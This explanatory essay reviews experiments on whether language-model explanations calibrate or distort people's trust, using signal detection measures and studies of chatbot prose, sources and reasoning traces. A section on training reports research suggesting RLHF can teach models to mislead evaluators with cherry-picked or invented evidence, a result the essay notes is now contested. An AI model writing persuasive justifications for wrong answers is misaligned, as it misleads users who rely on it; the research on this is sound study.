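# Do explanations make people trust or doubt a language model's answers?

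## Trust, reliance and what it means for them to be calibrated

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, often give reasons for their answers, whether or not the answers are right. Many people ask these models questions they could not answer themselves, so the reasons may be most of what they have to judge the answers by. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction run experiments to test whether reading these reasons makes people believe the model more, and whether people believe it when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong.

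Someone might ask a model whether Reno, Nevada, or Los Angeles lies further west. The model correctly answers "Reno", but many people would guess Los Angeles, and the answer alone doesn't help a doubtful reader. If the model also explains that the Californian coast slants to the south-east, so Los Angeles sits at about 118 degrees west and Reno at nearly 120, the reader can look up both numbers in a minute and ought to trust the answer more.

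But suppose the model had answered "Los Angeles", and explained that Los Angeles is near the Pacific coast while Nevada lies inland, to the east of California. All of this is true, and the explanation sounds at least as convincing as the one about longitudes, but the answer is wrong. Ideally, an explanation would raise the reader's trust in "Reno" and lower it in "Los Angeles". We need experiments to find out whether real explanations come close to this, and we need some definitions to run them.

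### Trust and reliance

*Trust* is a user's belief that the model's answers are right, which researchers usually measure by asking for a rating. *Reliance* is what the user does, which in most experiments means accepting or rejecting an answer. A user who accepts a wrong answer *overrelies* on the model, and one who rejects a right answer *underrelies* on it. Trust is *calibrated* when it matches how often and in which cases the model is right.

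The vocabulary of trust and calibration comes from research on autopilots and industrial control. Lee and See (2004) brought that research together in *Trust in automation*, which later work on AI builds on. They begin with cases where people trusted automation too much or too little. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over while it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See plot trust against what a system can do. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's capabilities. They call trust that exceeds those capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They credit the idea of calibration to earlier work going back to 1987,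 but they gave it its usual form.

They also distinguished trust from reliance. Trust, in their definition, is "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose, while reliance is behaviour. Trust can lead to an intention to rely on something, and circumstances then affect whether the person acts on that intention, so trust and reliance don't always match. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or trust it but be even more confident of doing the job by hand. The same applies to language models. A student with an hour left before a deadline may paste in an answer she doubts, and a pharmacist may look up a dose even though he is fairly sure the model got it right.

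Trust ratings are also hard to interpret. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, most of them in Germany and Switzerland, about ChatGPT and its hallucinations, which are plausible but false outputs. One respondent wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but said the figure drops to 70 or 80% when the answer has to be correct. The model is equally accurate in both situations, so the rating must reflect the stakes as well as the model. About half of the users (49%) reported that hallucinations had not changed their trust. We cannot tell from their answers whether they were complacent or were already wary and had no reason to change, though either is possible.

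For these reasons, researchers increasingly look at what people do. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, went through 729 search results and found 22 experiments that used objective measures of whether people relied on AI advice appropriately. They conclude that high ratings of trust or confidence do not necessarily show that someone relies on the system at the right times. For instance, a user may give a high rating to a system that merely agrees with him.

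By their count, 13 of the 22 studies measured overreliance and only eight measured underreliance, so researchers have studied excessive reliance more than needless doubt. Twenty of the 22 recruited laypeople or crowd workers, and many set tasks unrelated to the participants' knowledge. Most of the evidence therefore comes from people with little expertise and little at stake.

### Calibration on average and case by case

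Trust in a model is calibrated when a person accepts its answers about as often as they are right, and accepts them in the cases where they are right. A person can meet the first condition without the second. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and two people, Ruth and Colin, read the same 100 answers and each accept 80. Both accept answers at the right rate, but either may have accepted some wrong answers and rejected some correct ones.

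| | Right answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Total accepted | Sound decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 80 | 68 |
| Colin | 76 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 80 | 92 |

On average, Ruth and Colin are both perfectly calibrated. If an experimenter asked them how often the model is right, both might correctly say "80%". But Ruth accepts four in five answers regardless of whether they are right, while Colin spots most of the wrong ones. Ruth's average calibration even leaves her worse off than if she had accepted every answer without reading it, which would have given her 80 sound decisions instead of 68.

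Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, describe the same gap in the confidence scores that models attach to their answers. A model that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for picking out the errors. They call the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones discrimination. In their simulation, a model gets 25% of its answers wrong and has confidence scores about as informative as those in published studies. To bring its errors down to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, it must also withhold 52% of its right ones. Similarly, a reader who can only vaguely tell good answers from bad must reject a lot of good answers to reject most of the errors.

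In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked participants to read a question with a model's answer and explanation, then estimate the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability that the model itself assigned to its answer, which users normally don't see. Participants overestimated the model's accuracy, and they were worse than the model's own probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. The default explanations therefore did not convey some of the information the model had about which answers were likely to be wrong. The study used older models, such as GPT-3.5, so the size of the gap may well have changed.

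Lee and See anticipated this distinction. Alongside calibration, they list *resolution*, which is how finely a person's trust separates different levels of capability, and *specificity*, which is whether trust follows the performance of a particular function at a particular moment. A general feeling that "this model is pretty good" has little resolution or specificity.

Judging people's reliance case by case can seem harsh, because it counts a sensible decision to defer to an AI as overreliance whenever the AI turns out to be wrong. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu's *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a 2024 Microsoft synthesis of about 50 papers, takes this objection from the researchers Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time at some task and the AI is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, deferring to the AI is a sensible choice, even on the rare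 occasion when the AI is wrong. Fok and Weld would therefore grade the strategy instead of the outcome.

They are right about a single decision, but over many decisions, the outcomes still show whether an explanation helped anyone tell good answers from bad. A person can follow a sensible strategy with or without that help. Passi and colleagues also raise the more practical difficulty that much of what language models write is partly right. Most experiments avoid this by using questions with one correct answer.

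### Two numbers for what an explanation does

An experiment on reliance yields two basic rates: the share of right answers that people accept and the share of wrong answers that they accept. Neither means much alone. For example, someone who accepts every answer scores 100% on the right answers but also accepts all the wrong ones.

Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology built around tasks such as picking out a faint tone in noise, turns the two rates into two more useful numbers. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who check AI outputs for errors. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, followed them and used these formulas:

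d′ = z(accept given right) − z(accept given wrong)

c = −½ × [z(accept given right) + z(accept given wrong)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z of 50% is 0, z of 84% is about 1, and z of 16% is about −1.

If we plot how plausible each answer seems to a reader, the right answers form one bell curve and the wrong answers form another, lower on the scale. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines d′ (pronounced "d prime"), for people working with automated classifiers, as the distance between the two peaks. The number d′ measures how well the reader can tell right answers from wrong ones, and at zero the reader cannot do so at all. The number c is the reader's threshold for accepting an answer, measured from the midpoint between the peaks. A reader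 with a negative c accepts answers readily, and one with a positive c is hard to convince. Ruth has a d′ of 0 and a c of −0.8. Colin has a d′ of 2.5 and a c of −0.4.

Suppose people who see answers without explanations accept 69% of the right ones and 31% of the wrong ones. The table compares this baseline with two hypothetical explanations, one that changes only the threshold and one that changes only discrimination. The last two columns show the number of sound decisions per 100 answers for a model that is right 80% of the time and for one that is right half the time.

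| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c | Sound decisions, model 80% right | Sound decisions, model 50% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 | 69 | 69 |
| Explanation that moves only c | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 | 77 | 67 |
| Explanation that moves only d′ | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 | 84 | 84 |

Both explanations raise the acceptance of right answers from 69% to 84%, so an experimenter who tested only right answers would think the explanations equally good. But people accept half of the wrong answers after one explanation and about a sixth after the other.

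The last two columns show that the effect of an explanation that merely persuades depends on the model's accuracy. When the model is usually right, such an explanation raises the number of sound decisions from 69 to 77, because most of what it persuades people of is true. When the model is right half the time, the same explanation makes decisions slightly worse. Berger and colleagues derive the general rule that if an AI is more accurate than the person, accepting its advice more readily improves the person's decisions.

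Experimenters often choose the second situation. For example, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) showed each participant four right answers and four wrong ones. This is a reasonable choice, because a nearly perfect model would give people hardly any wrong answers to accept. But the accuracy figures from such a study make persuasion look worse than it would be with a model that seldom errs. An advantage of d′ and c is that their formulas do not depend on the mix of right and wrong answers, although people may shift their threshold once they notice how often the model fails.

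The formulas assume two bell curves of equal width. They also break down when someone accepts all the right answers or none of the wrong ones, because z is infinite at 100% and 0%. With four answers of each kind, that will happen often, and analysts then apply a small correction. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) does this in its design for a test of how well job candidates work with AI. It also uses the same framework to treat overreliance as a threshold that is too lenient and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict, so a candidate cannot score well by doubting everything.

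Studies also differ in which answers they count. In some, people see the model's answer immediately, while in others they first commit to their own answer, and the researchers count only cases where the AI disagreed. Raees and Papangelis found this two-step design in 20 of the 22 studies they examined. Its defenders argue that when the person and the AI agree from the start, researchers can't tell whether the person relied on the AI.

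The choice matters a good deal for c. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions and found that people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. These pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6. People were poor at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones and were reluctant to switch, which differs from the usual picture of users who accept whatever an AI tells them. But they had already committed to an answer, and people who ask a chatbot a question often don't have one yet.

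Four of the ten datasets included conditions with explanations, and Berger and colleagues found no clear overall pattern in how the explanations affected d′ or c. Most of those explanations were highlighted words, heatmaps or examples from older classifiers, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of a page of fluent prose.

### Reasons for an answer and accounts of how it came about

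"Explanation" has two meanings in this research. A *justification* gives reasons to think the answer is right. If a model says that Reno is west of Los Angeles, for example, a justification could give the two cities' longitudes. An *account of process* describes how the model reached the answer. It may have compared the longitudes or repeated the answer to a trivia question that appears all over the web.

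A justification can support an answer without describing how the model produced it. The longitudes support "Reno" even if they played no part in producing it. An accurate account of process, in turn, may describe how a model arrived at nonsense. The two also need different tests. A reader can check the longitudes in an atlas, but checking an account of process requires examining the model to see whether the stated reasons are the ones that produced the answer. Researchers call this property *faithfulness*.

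Passi and colleagues make a similar distinction between explanations that help people verify an output and those that help them understand why the AI produced it. The first kind is more directly useful to someone deciding whether to accept a single answer. The second could be useful for longer. Lee and See argue that people base their trust in a machine on its past performance, their understanding of how it works, or what its designers meant it for, and an accurate explanation of why the AI produced an answer would add to that understanding. It might even let a reader predict how the model would answer a changed question, which researchers call *counterfactual simulatability*.

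Many recent models write a long step-by-step text, called a *reasoning trace*, before they answer. Because the trace comes first and reads like someone working through a problem, people tend to take it for an account of how the model reached its answer. Palod and colleagues are sceptical of that reading. They also point out that users of the leading commercial models do not see the trace itself. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show a summary of it.

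In their own experiment, some of the explanations came from a different model than the answers did. DeepSeek R1, whose full traces are public, answered the questions. GPT-4o-mini summarized its traces, and DeepSeek V3 wrote justifications after the fact. Such a justification may be sound, but DeepSeek V3 did not carry out the reasoning that led to R1's answer. In an ordinary chat window, users can't easily tell whether they are reading a trace, a summary or a justification written afterward.

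### What explanations might do to a reader

Researchers disagree about how explanations affect people's judgment of answers. On one view, fluent explanations persuade people to accept more answers, both right and wrong, so c falls and d′ stays about the same. On another, explanations expose mistakes by giving people something to check, so d′ rises wherever checking the reasons is easier than solving the problem from scratch. A third view is that explanations put people off. Readers who see the hedges, the gaps or the length of the reasoning may start to doubt good answers, in which case c rises.

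## The view that explanations persuade people of right and wrong answers alike

A language model can write a plausible justification for almost any answer, including a wrong one. Such a justification is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right, but readers may still find it convincing.

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that people can rate ChatGPT's justifications for wrong answers about as highly as its justifications for right ones. They took twelve factual questions with two possible answers each and had ChatGPT write a paragraph explaining why each answer, right or wrong, was correct. Then 308 people rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well such responses justified their answers. Among responses without links to sources, those defending right answers averaged 5.52 and those defending wrong answers averaged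 5.51.

### The finding before chatbots

This view predates chatbots. Many researchers had hoped that explanations would show people when to overrule an AI classifier, and several experiments seemed to confirm this, because people who saw explanations made better decisions than people working alone. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in nearly all of these experiments, the AI was more accurate than the people. In one, which involved spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time on their own, the AI was right 87% of the time, and people with the AI's help were right 75% of the time. Anything that made people defer to the AI more would have raised their accuracy, and always deferring would have raised it to 87%.

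Bansal and colleagues removed this shortcut by choosing tasks on which people working alone did about as well as the AI. Participants judged whether beer reviews and Amazon book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually highlighted words. The researchers found no program that could write a reasonable explanation of an LSAT answer, so one of them wrote short arguments by hand, including arguments for wrong answers.

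On all three tasks, people who saw explanations were no more accurate overall than people who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence score. For the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, the explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw an explanation of its recommendation did about 5% better than those who saw only the confidence score. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on this task were ones most people could spot themselves. Participants also found out after each review whether they had been right, so a few blatant errors may have led them to rely on the AI less. Explanations seem to have been least persuasive where readers could judge the answers unaided.

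### An experiment with ordinary chatbot prose

Kim and colleagues began by watching 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. The participants agreed with ChatGPT 33 of the 34 times its first answer was right, and nine of the 13 times it was wrong. Many judged an answer by how well ChatGPT explained it. One was so impressed by an explanation that they said, "I would put this on my homework and submit it".

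The main experiment used a 2×2×2 design, varying whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with three clickable sources. Each of the 308 participants answered eight questions and saw one response of each type, supposedly from a system called Theta. The researchers did not tell participants that half of Theta's answers were wrong, and gave no feedback along the way. Participants could click on the sources but were asked not to search the web.

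The questions were deliberately hard. The researchers wrote 32 of them from two National Geographic Kids books of odd facts, tried them on 50 people, and kept the twelve that fewer than half answered correctly. One was "Do more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil?" (The true share is about half.)

When answers came without sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. It also made people more confident in their own final answers, by 0.7 points on a seven-point scale when Theta was right and by 0.55 when it was wrong. Among people who saw a wrong answer, 65% wanted to ask a follow-up question when they had neither an explanation nor sources, but only 28% did when they had an explanation. Asking a follow-up question is one of the easier ways to uncover a chatbot's mistake, so this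 drop may matter as much as the increase in agreement.

The table gives the agreement rates that Kim and colleagues published, and the d′, c and sound decisions per 100 answers calculated from them. The last column is based on the assumption that people would respond in the same way to a model that is right 80% of the time.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c | Sound decisions, model 50% right | Sound decisions, model 80% right |
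|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 | 45 | 58 |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 | 48 | 66 |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 | 53 | 65 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 | 52 | 69 |

A negative d′ means that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because of the choice of questions. If most people get a question wrong, the wrong answer sounds right to them, and they will readily accept it from an AI. With ordinary questions, d′ would probably be higher in all four rows, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the values themselves.

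The explanations mainly made people easier to convince. Adding one lowered c by about 0.25, with or without sources. Its effect on d′ was small and inconsistent, a rise of 0.17 without sources and a fall of 0.05 with them. If we treat every answer as independent, which is only roughly true, then without sources the fall in c is about three standard errors and the rise in d′ is about one.

Sources had nearly the opposite effect. They hardly changed c, but they raised d′ by about 0.5 when there was no explanation and by about 0.3 when there was one. They also helped people judge the explanations. People rated the justifications of right and wrong answers about equally without sources, but with sources they gave those of right answers 5.99 and those of wrong answers 5.44.

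These figures pool all participants' answers, because each person saw only one response of each type, which is too few to calculate an individual d′. Pooling people with different thresholds tends to pull d′ towards zero. ChatGPT also wrote its explanations to defend answers that the researchers had picked, though Kim and colleagues say it wrote similar text when they simply asked it the question.

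Persuasion can help when the model is usually right, as the last column of the table shows. People who saw only an explanation would make 66 sound decisions out of 100, compared with 58 for people who saw a bare answer and 65 for people who saw only sources. Kim and colleagues similarly note that where models are much more accurate than their users, sources alone can leave people worse off than sources with an explanation. But people who saw an explanation would also accept more of the model's remaining errors and feel surer of them.

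### What readers checked and what they noticed

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, while 45 clicked on at least one every time they had the chance. Those who clicked did better, particularly when Theta was wrong. In those cases, they reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% when people had sources but did not click on them. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this difference may come from careful people clicking more. Those who clicked also spent about two minutes on a question instead of one, which may be more than many people will spend on trivia.

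The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, but chatbots sometimes give links that are broken, irrelevant or invented. Several participants wrote that the mere presence of sources made Theta more credible, so a bad link could persuade people who don't open it.

Some readers paid attention to what the explanations said, which counts against any version of the view that assumes people don't read them. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the Brazil question, for example, Theta answered "yes" but then put Brazil's population at 213 million and South America's at 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent.

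About seven in ten people still accepted an answer whose own explanation undermined it. The contradictions were easy to spot, and anyone who compared the two population figures would have found the one about Brazil. But the comparison rests on only three questions, and the researchers did not vary the contradictions separately from the questions, so part of the gap could come from the questions themselves.

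### Why fluent reasons are convincing

Kim and colleagues suggest that people who lack the time or knowledge to assess an explanation judge it by surface features such as fluency. This is often sensible with other people. Someone bluffing about tax law tends to hesitate or become vague, so a smooth, detailed account is some evidence that the speaker knows the subject. But language models write just as smoothly when they are wrong, so the same habit can lead people to trust wrong answers.

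Steyvers and colleagues tested one surface feature, length. They gave 179 people answers with a long explanation, a short one or none. The long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words and the short ones 24 to 34. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and more confident still when the explanations were long. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical analysis favoured no difference between the two.

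Readers did little better with the explanations that the models wrote by default. Their AUC was about 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own probabilities. Readers were clearly overconfident on the multiple-choice questions, where the models were right only about half the time. Most of these readers knew little about the subjects. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, but they would have been right 39% of the time if they had kept its answer.

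They did pay attention to the wording, however, and their confidence closely followed whether an answer opened with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where this wording matched the model's own probability, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But people's own final answers did not improve, because a reader who suspects an error still needs some knowledge to correct it. So part of the problem with default explanations may be that they sound equally sure about everything.

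In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether more persuasive writing makes people rely more on an AI. Their 320 participants used GPT-4o's predictions to help them predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. One group saw only the AI's prediction, while the others also saw an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The extremely persuasive explanations, which used exaggerated and manipulative language, did not increase reliance further, and it seemed to taper off.

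Accuracy was about the same in all four groups. To find out why, the researchers ran an analysis they had not planned in advance and found that much of the additional reliance was on wrong predictions. Bansal and colleagues had reported the same pattern five years earlier for highlighted words and handwritten arguments.

An experiment on AI systems helps to separate the effect of fluency from that of content. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as judges of answers to questions about images, such as charts and medical scans. Adding a plain justification to each answer reduced the share of wrong answers the models rejected from 42% to 30%, and the share of right answers they rejected from 23% to 13%. On average, c (the tendency to reject answers) fell by 0.39, while d′ (the ability to tell right answers from wrong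 ones) barely changed. Deliberately persuasive arguments had about the same effect as plain ones.

Cai and colleagues also tried vacuous explanations, which had the form of an explanation but contained nothing specific to the question. These made the models slightly stricter, and explanations taken from a different question made them much stricter. So fluent text persuaded these models only if it supported the particular answer. This is at best a hint about human readers, because the study tested language models and two of the 14 hardly became more lenient at all. Kim and colleagues cite psychological research in which people found explanations compelling even when they had little content. But the models' behavior fits what happened with Theta, where readers were less easily persuaded when the details clashed. People may take specific, relevant details as evidence and seldom check whether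 they are true.

### Whether training makes models more convincing

Models may also have learned to write this way. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare different answers, and the training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Steyvers and colleagues point out that people tend to prefer long and detailed explanations, so RLHF may reward models for being convincing whether or not they are right. They also hypothesize that once a model has committed to an answer, it may produce the text that best fits that answer.

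*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) appears to show that RLHF can make a model's wrong answers more convincing. The researchers used RLHF to train a small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. Human evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The training barely improved the model's accuracy, but the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the experiment and from 47% to 70% in another. Some of the model's arguments relied on cherry-picked or invented evidence.

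This result is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs in the code. They think these bugs made the training unrealistic and let the model earn high scores very easily without doing the task properly. They fixed the problems in one experiment, reran it and found no evidence for the original claim.

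It is still plausible that preference training makes models more persuasive than they should be, but this experiment is no longer good evidence for that claim. The broader view that explanations persuade people of right and wrong answers alike doesn't depend on that claim, because a researcher wrote the LSAT arguments that misled people in 2021, without any preference training.

### When people know something the AI doesn't

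Most of these readers had little basis for disagreeing with the AI's answer. A fairer test of persuasion would give people a good reason to disagree. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) gave such a reason to 752 people who played hiring managers.

Participants decided whether to hire each of 40 invented candidates and earned a small bonus for each correct decision. They first decided alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. For the first 20 candidates, both they and the AI saw only scores for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also saw a score for "personality fit", which counted for more than either of the other scores in the formula that determined the correct decision. The researchers told participants plainly that the AI couldn't see this score. They designed the task so that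 people would be less accurate than the AI without the score and more accurate with it.

One group saw only a spinner and the words "AI is thinking". A second saw a paragraph of reasoning before the recommendation, and a third saw a longer version with three lines of argument.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, same information as the AI | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
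| Agreement, with knowledge the AI lacked | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra knowledge | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

All three groups agreed with the AI less once they had information it lacked, so they weren't following it blindly. But even when they had good reason to overrule it, people who saw its reasoning agreed with it about four percentage points more often than those who didn't. They also benefited less from the extra information, and deciding on their own first did not prevent this.

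The loss is modest, since even the group that saw the most reasoning kept 15 of the 18 points. The researchers measured each group's gain from its accuracy in the first half. Seeing the reasoning had raised that accuracy a little, because it led people to follow an AI that was then more accurate than they were. So the gain may be smaller partly because these people started from a higher accuracy.

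Length made no difference here, which seems at odds with the results of Steyvers and colleagues. The results may differ because the brief version already contained a complete argument, or because Chen and colleagues measured decisions while Steyvers and colleagues asked for confidence ratings. A slightly higher confidence rating need not change a person's decision.

The "reasoning" that participants read in this experiment was also a rewritten version of the model's reasoning trace. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the recommendations, but its full trace was too long to show. For the longer version, the researchers had a language model turn the trace into three reasons supporting the final decision, written as if someone were working through the problem at that moment. The shorter version kept a single line of argument. Both versions were in effect one-sided justifications, and a real trace, with its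 false starts and second thoughts, might have been less persuasive.

### Evidence on the other side

The link between explanations and trust looks much weaker when researchers average over many studies. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024 and found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable an AI system was and how much people trusted it. That accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust. If explanations were as persuasive as the view holds, one might expect a stronger correlation.

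The results behind the average vary a lot, and Atf and Lewis estimate that about 78% of that variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Their analysis also focuses on systems that don't generate text, such as image classifiers and decision trees, and a chart of which factors mattered most may be much less persuasive than a paragraph of prose.

A correlation between explanations and trust cannot show whether the trust is deserved. Two thirds of the studies measured trust with surveys. Suppose explanations raise people's trust by one point both in a system that is right 95% of the time and in one that is right 55% of the time. Both results would count equally towards a positive correlation, though the second might seriously harm users. An explanation that led people to rightly stop trusting a poor system would count against explanations. To tell these cases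 apart, we need to know when the AI was right and what people did. Atf and Lewis themselves distinguish trust from trustworthiness, a property of the system, and advise designers to work on the latter.

Two recent experiments looked at what people do, and their results fit this view less well. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared four kinds of support on LSAT questions. People who saw explanations written by a language model agreed with 89.2% of the AI's right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones. Both rates were the highest of the four, though people still left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected. Bansal and colleagues had earlier found, on questions from the same test, that explanations made people worse at dealing with the AI's errors.

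*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the other experiment, a fact-checking task in which people could open two passages of evidence for each claim. Explanations did not increase overreliance in this task, and some participants used the evidence to identify explanations that were persuasive but misleading. Unlike the people who saw Theta's links, most participants opened the evidence, with 64% opening both passages for every claim and only three people never opening any.

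## The view that explanations help people catch errors when checking is easy

Some explanations let readers check an answer without trusting whoever gave it. Suppose someone asks a model whether 8,633 is prime, and it says no, because 89 × 97 = 8,633. Finding those factors by hand could take a quarter of an hour, but multiplying them takes a minute. If the product is right, so is the answer, regardless of how fluently the model put it. On this view, explanations help people catch errors when they make answers easier to check, and explanations that don't do this can only persuade.

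### What makes an explanation checkable

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves someone's decision about an AI's answer only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. The paper compares the best explanations to what computer scientists call certificates. For example, finding a way to colour a complicated map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match can take a very long time, but anyone can check a finished map quickly.

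The same kind of explanation may help a reader check the answer to one question but not another. If an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, the reader can see that the answer is right. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI calls a film review positive and highlights a line praising the special effects. The review does contain that line, but it ends by calling the film terrible. The highlighting makes the wrong answer look reasonable, and the reader has to read the whole review to find the error.

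To see whether this distinction explains earlier results, Fok and Weld listed 29 tasks from published experiments. They judged that the explanations let people verify the answers in five of them. In all five, people with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it also happened when people saw just the AI's answers and confidence scores.

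The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld found it by sorting experiments whose results were already published, and at least one of their judgments looks doubtful. They classed explanations of LSAT questions as impossible for people to verify, but explanations helped people with LSAT questions in a later experiment.

Fok and Weld also predicted the result of an experiment that had not yet taken place. Suppose an AI says which of three exits from a maze is closest and draws the path to the exit it chose. They expect this to help very little, because the reader still can't tell whether another exit is closer. If the AI drew the shortest path to each of the three exits, the reader could compare them, and the explanation should help.

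A checkable explanation can be useful even if the AI is usually wrong. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that labels only 10% of images correctly but explains itself so well that people always know when it is right. Someone who labels 80% of images correctly alone would use the AI's label when it was right and their own otherwise, scoring 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. Someone who accepted every label because they found the AI persuasive would score 10%.

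Checking an explanation doesn't always show whether the answer is right. If 89 × 97 did not equal 8,633, the reader would know that the explanation was wrong, but 8,633 might still not be prime. She would have to work out the answer herself, or she might reject a right answer because the model gave a bad reason for it.

Fok and Weld also argue that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether the reader can verify the answer.

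### When checking is worth the trouble

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain, though perhaps not consciously. If so, overreliance is a choice that changes with the circumstances, not an unavoidable bias.

We can turn their account into a simple rule. Checking is worthwhile when

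p × q × L > C

Here p is the reader's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong, q is the chance that checking would reveal the error, L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and C is the effort checking takes.

For example, suppose a tenant asks a model whether her 40-page lease allows pets, and it says yes. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the answer is wrong, and a mistake would lead to about 300 minutes of trouble with her landlord. If the model quotes clause 17 and gives the page number, she can check the clause in a minute, which we can suppose would reveal 80% of errors. If the model only says that leases of this type normally allow pets, she has to read the whole lease, which would reveal 90% of errors but take 40 minutes.

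| | p | q | L (minutes) | p × q × L | C (minutes) | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model quotes the clause | 10% | 80% | 300 | 24 | 1 | Yes |
| Model gives a general reason | 10% | 90% | 300 | 27 | 40 | No |
| General reason, with twice as much at stake | 10% | 90% | 600 | 54 | 40 | Yes |
| The same, but the reason halves her doubt | 5% | 90% | 600 | 27 | 40 | No |

The quoted clause makes checking worthwhile because it cuts the time needed from 40 minutes to one. With only a general reason, she should accept the answer unless the stakes are high. Even when they are high, she will decide not to read the lease if the reason sounds convincing enough to halve her doubt. An explanation can therefore make checking easier and also make people less inclined to check. This may have happened with Theta, the chatbot whose explanations made people much less likely to want to ask a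 follow-up question. A long run of right answers would also lower p, so people may check less as they gain experience with a model.

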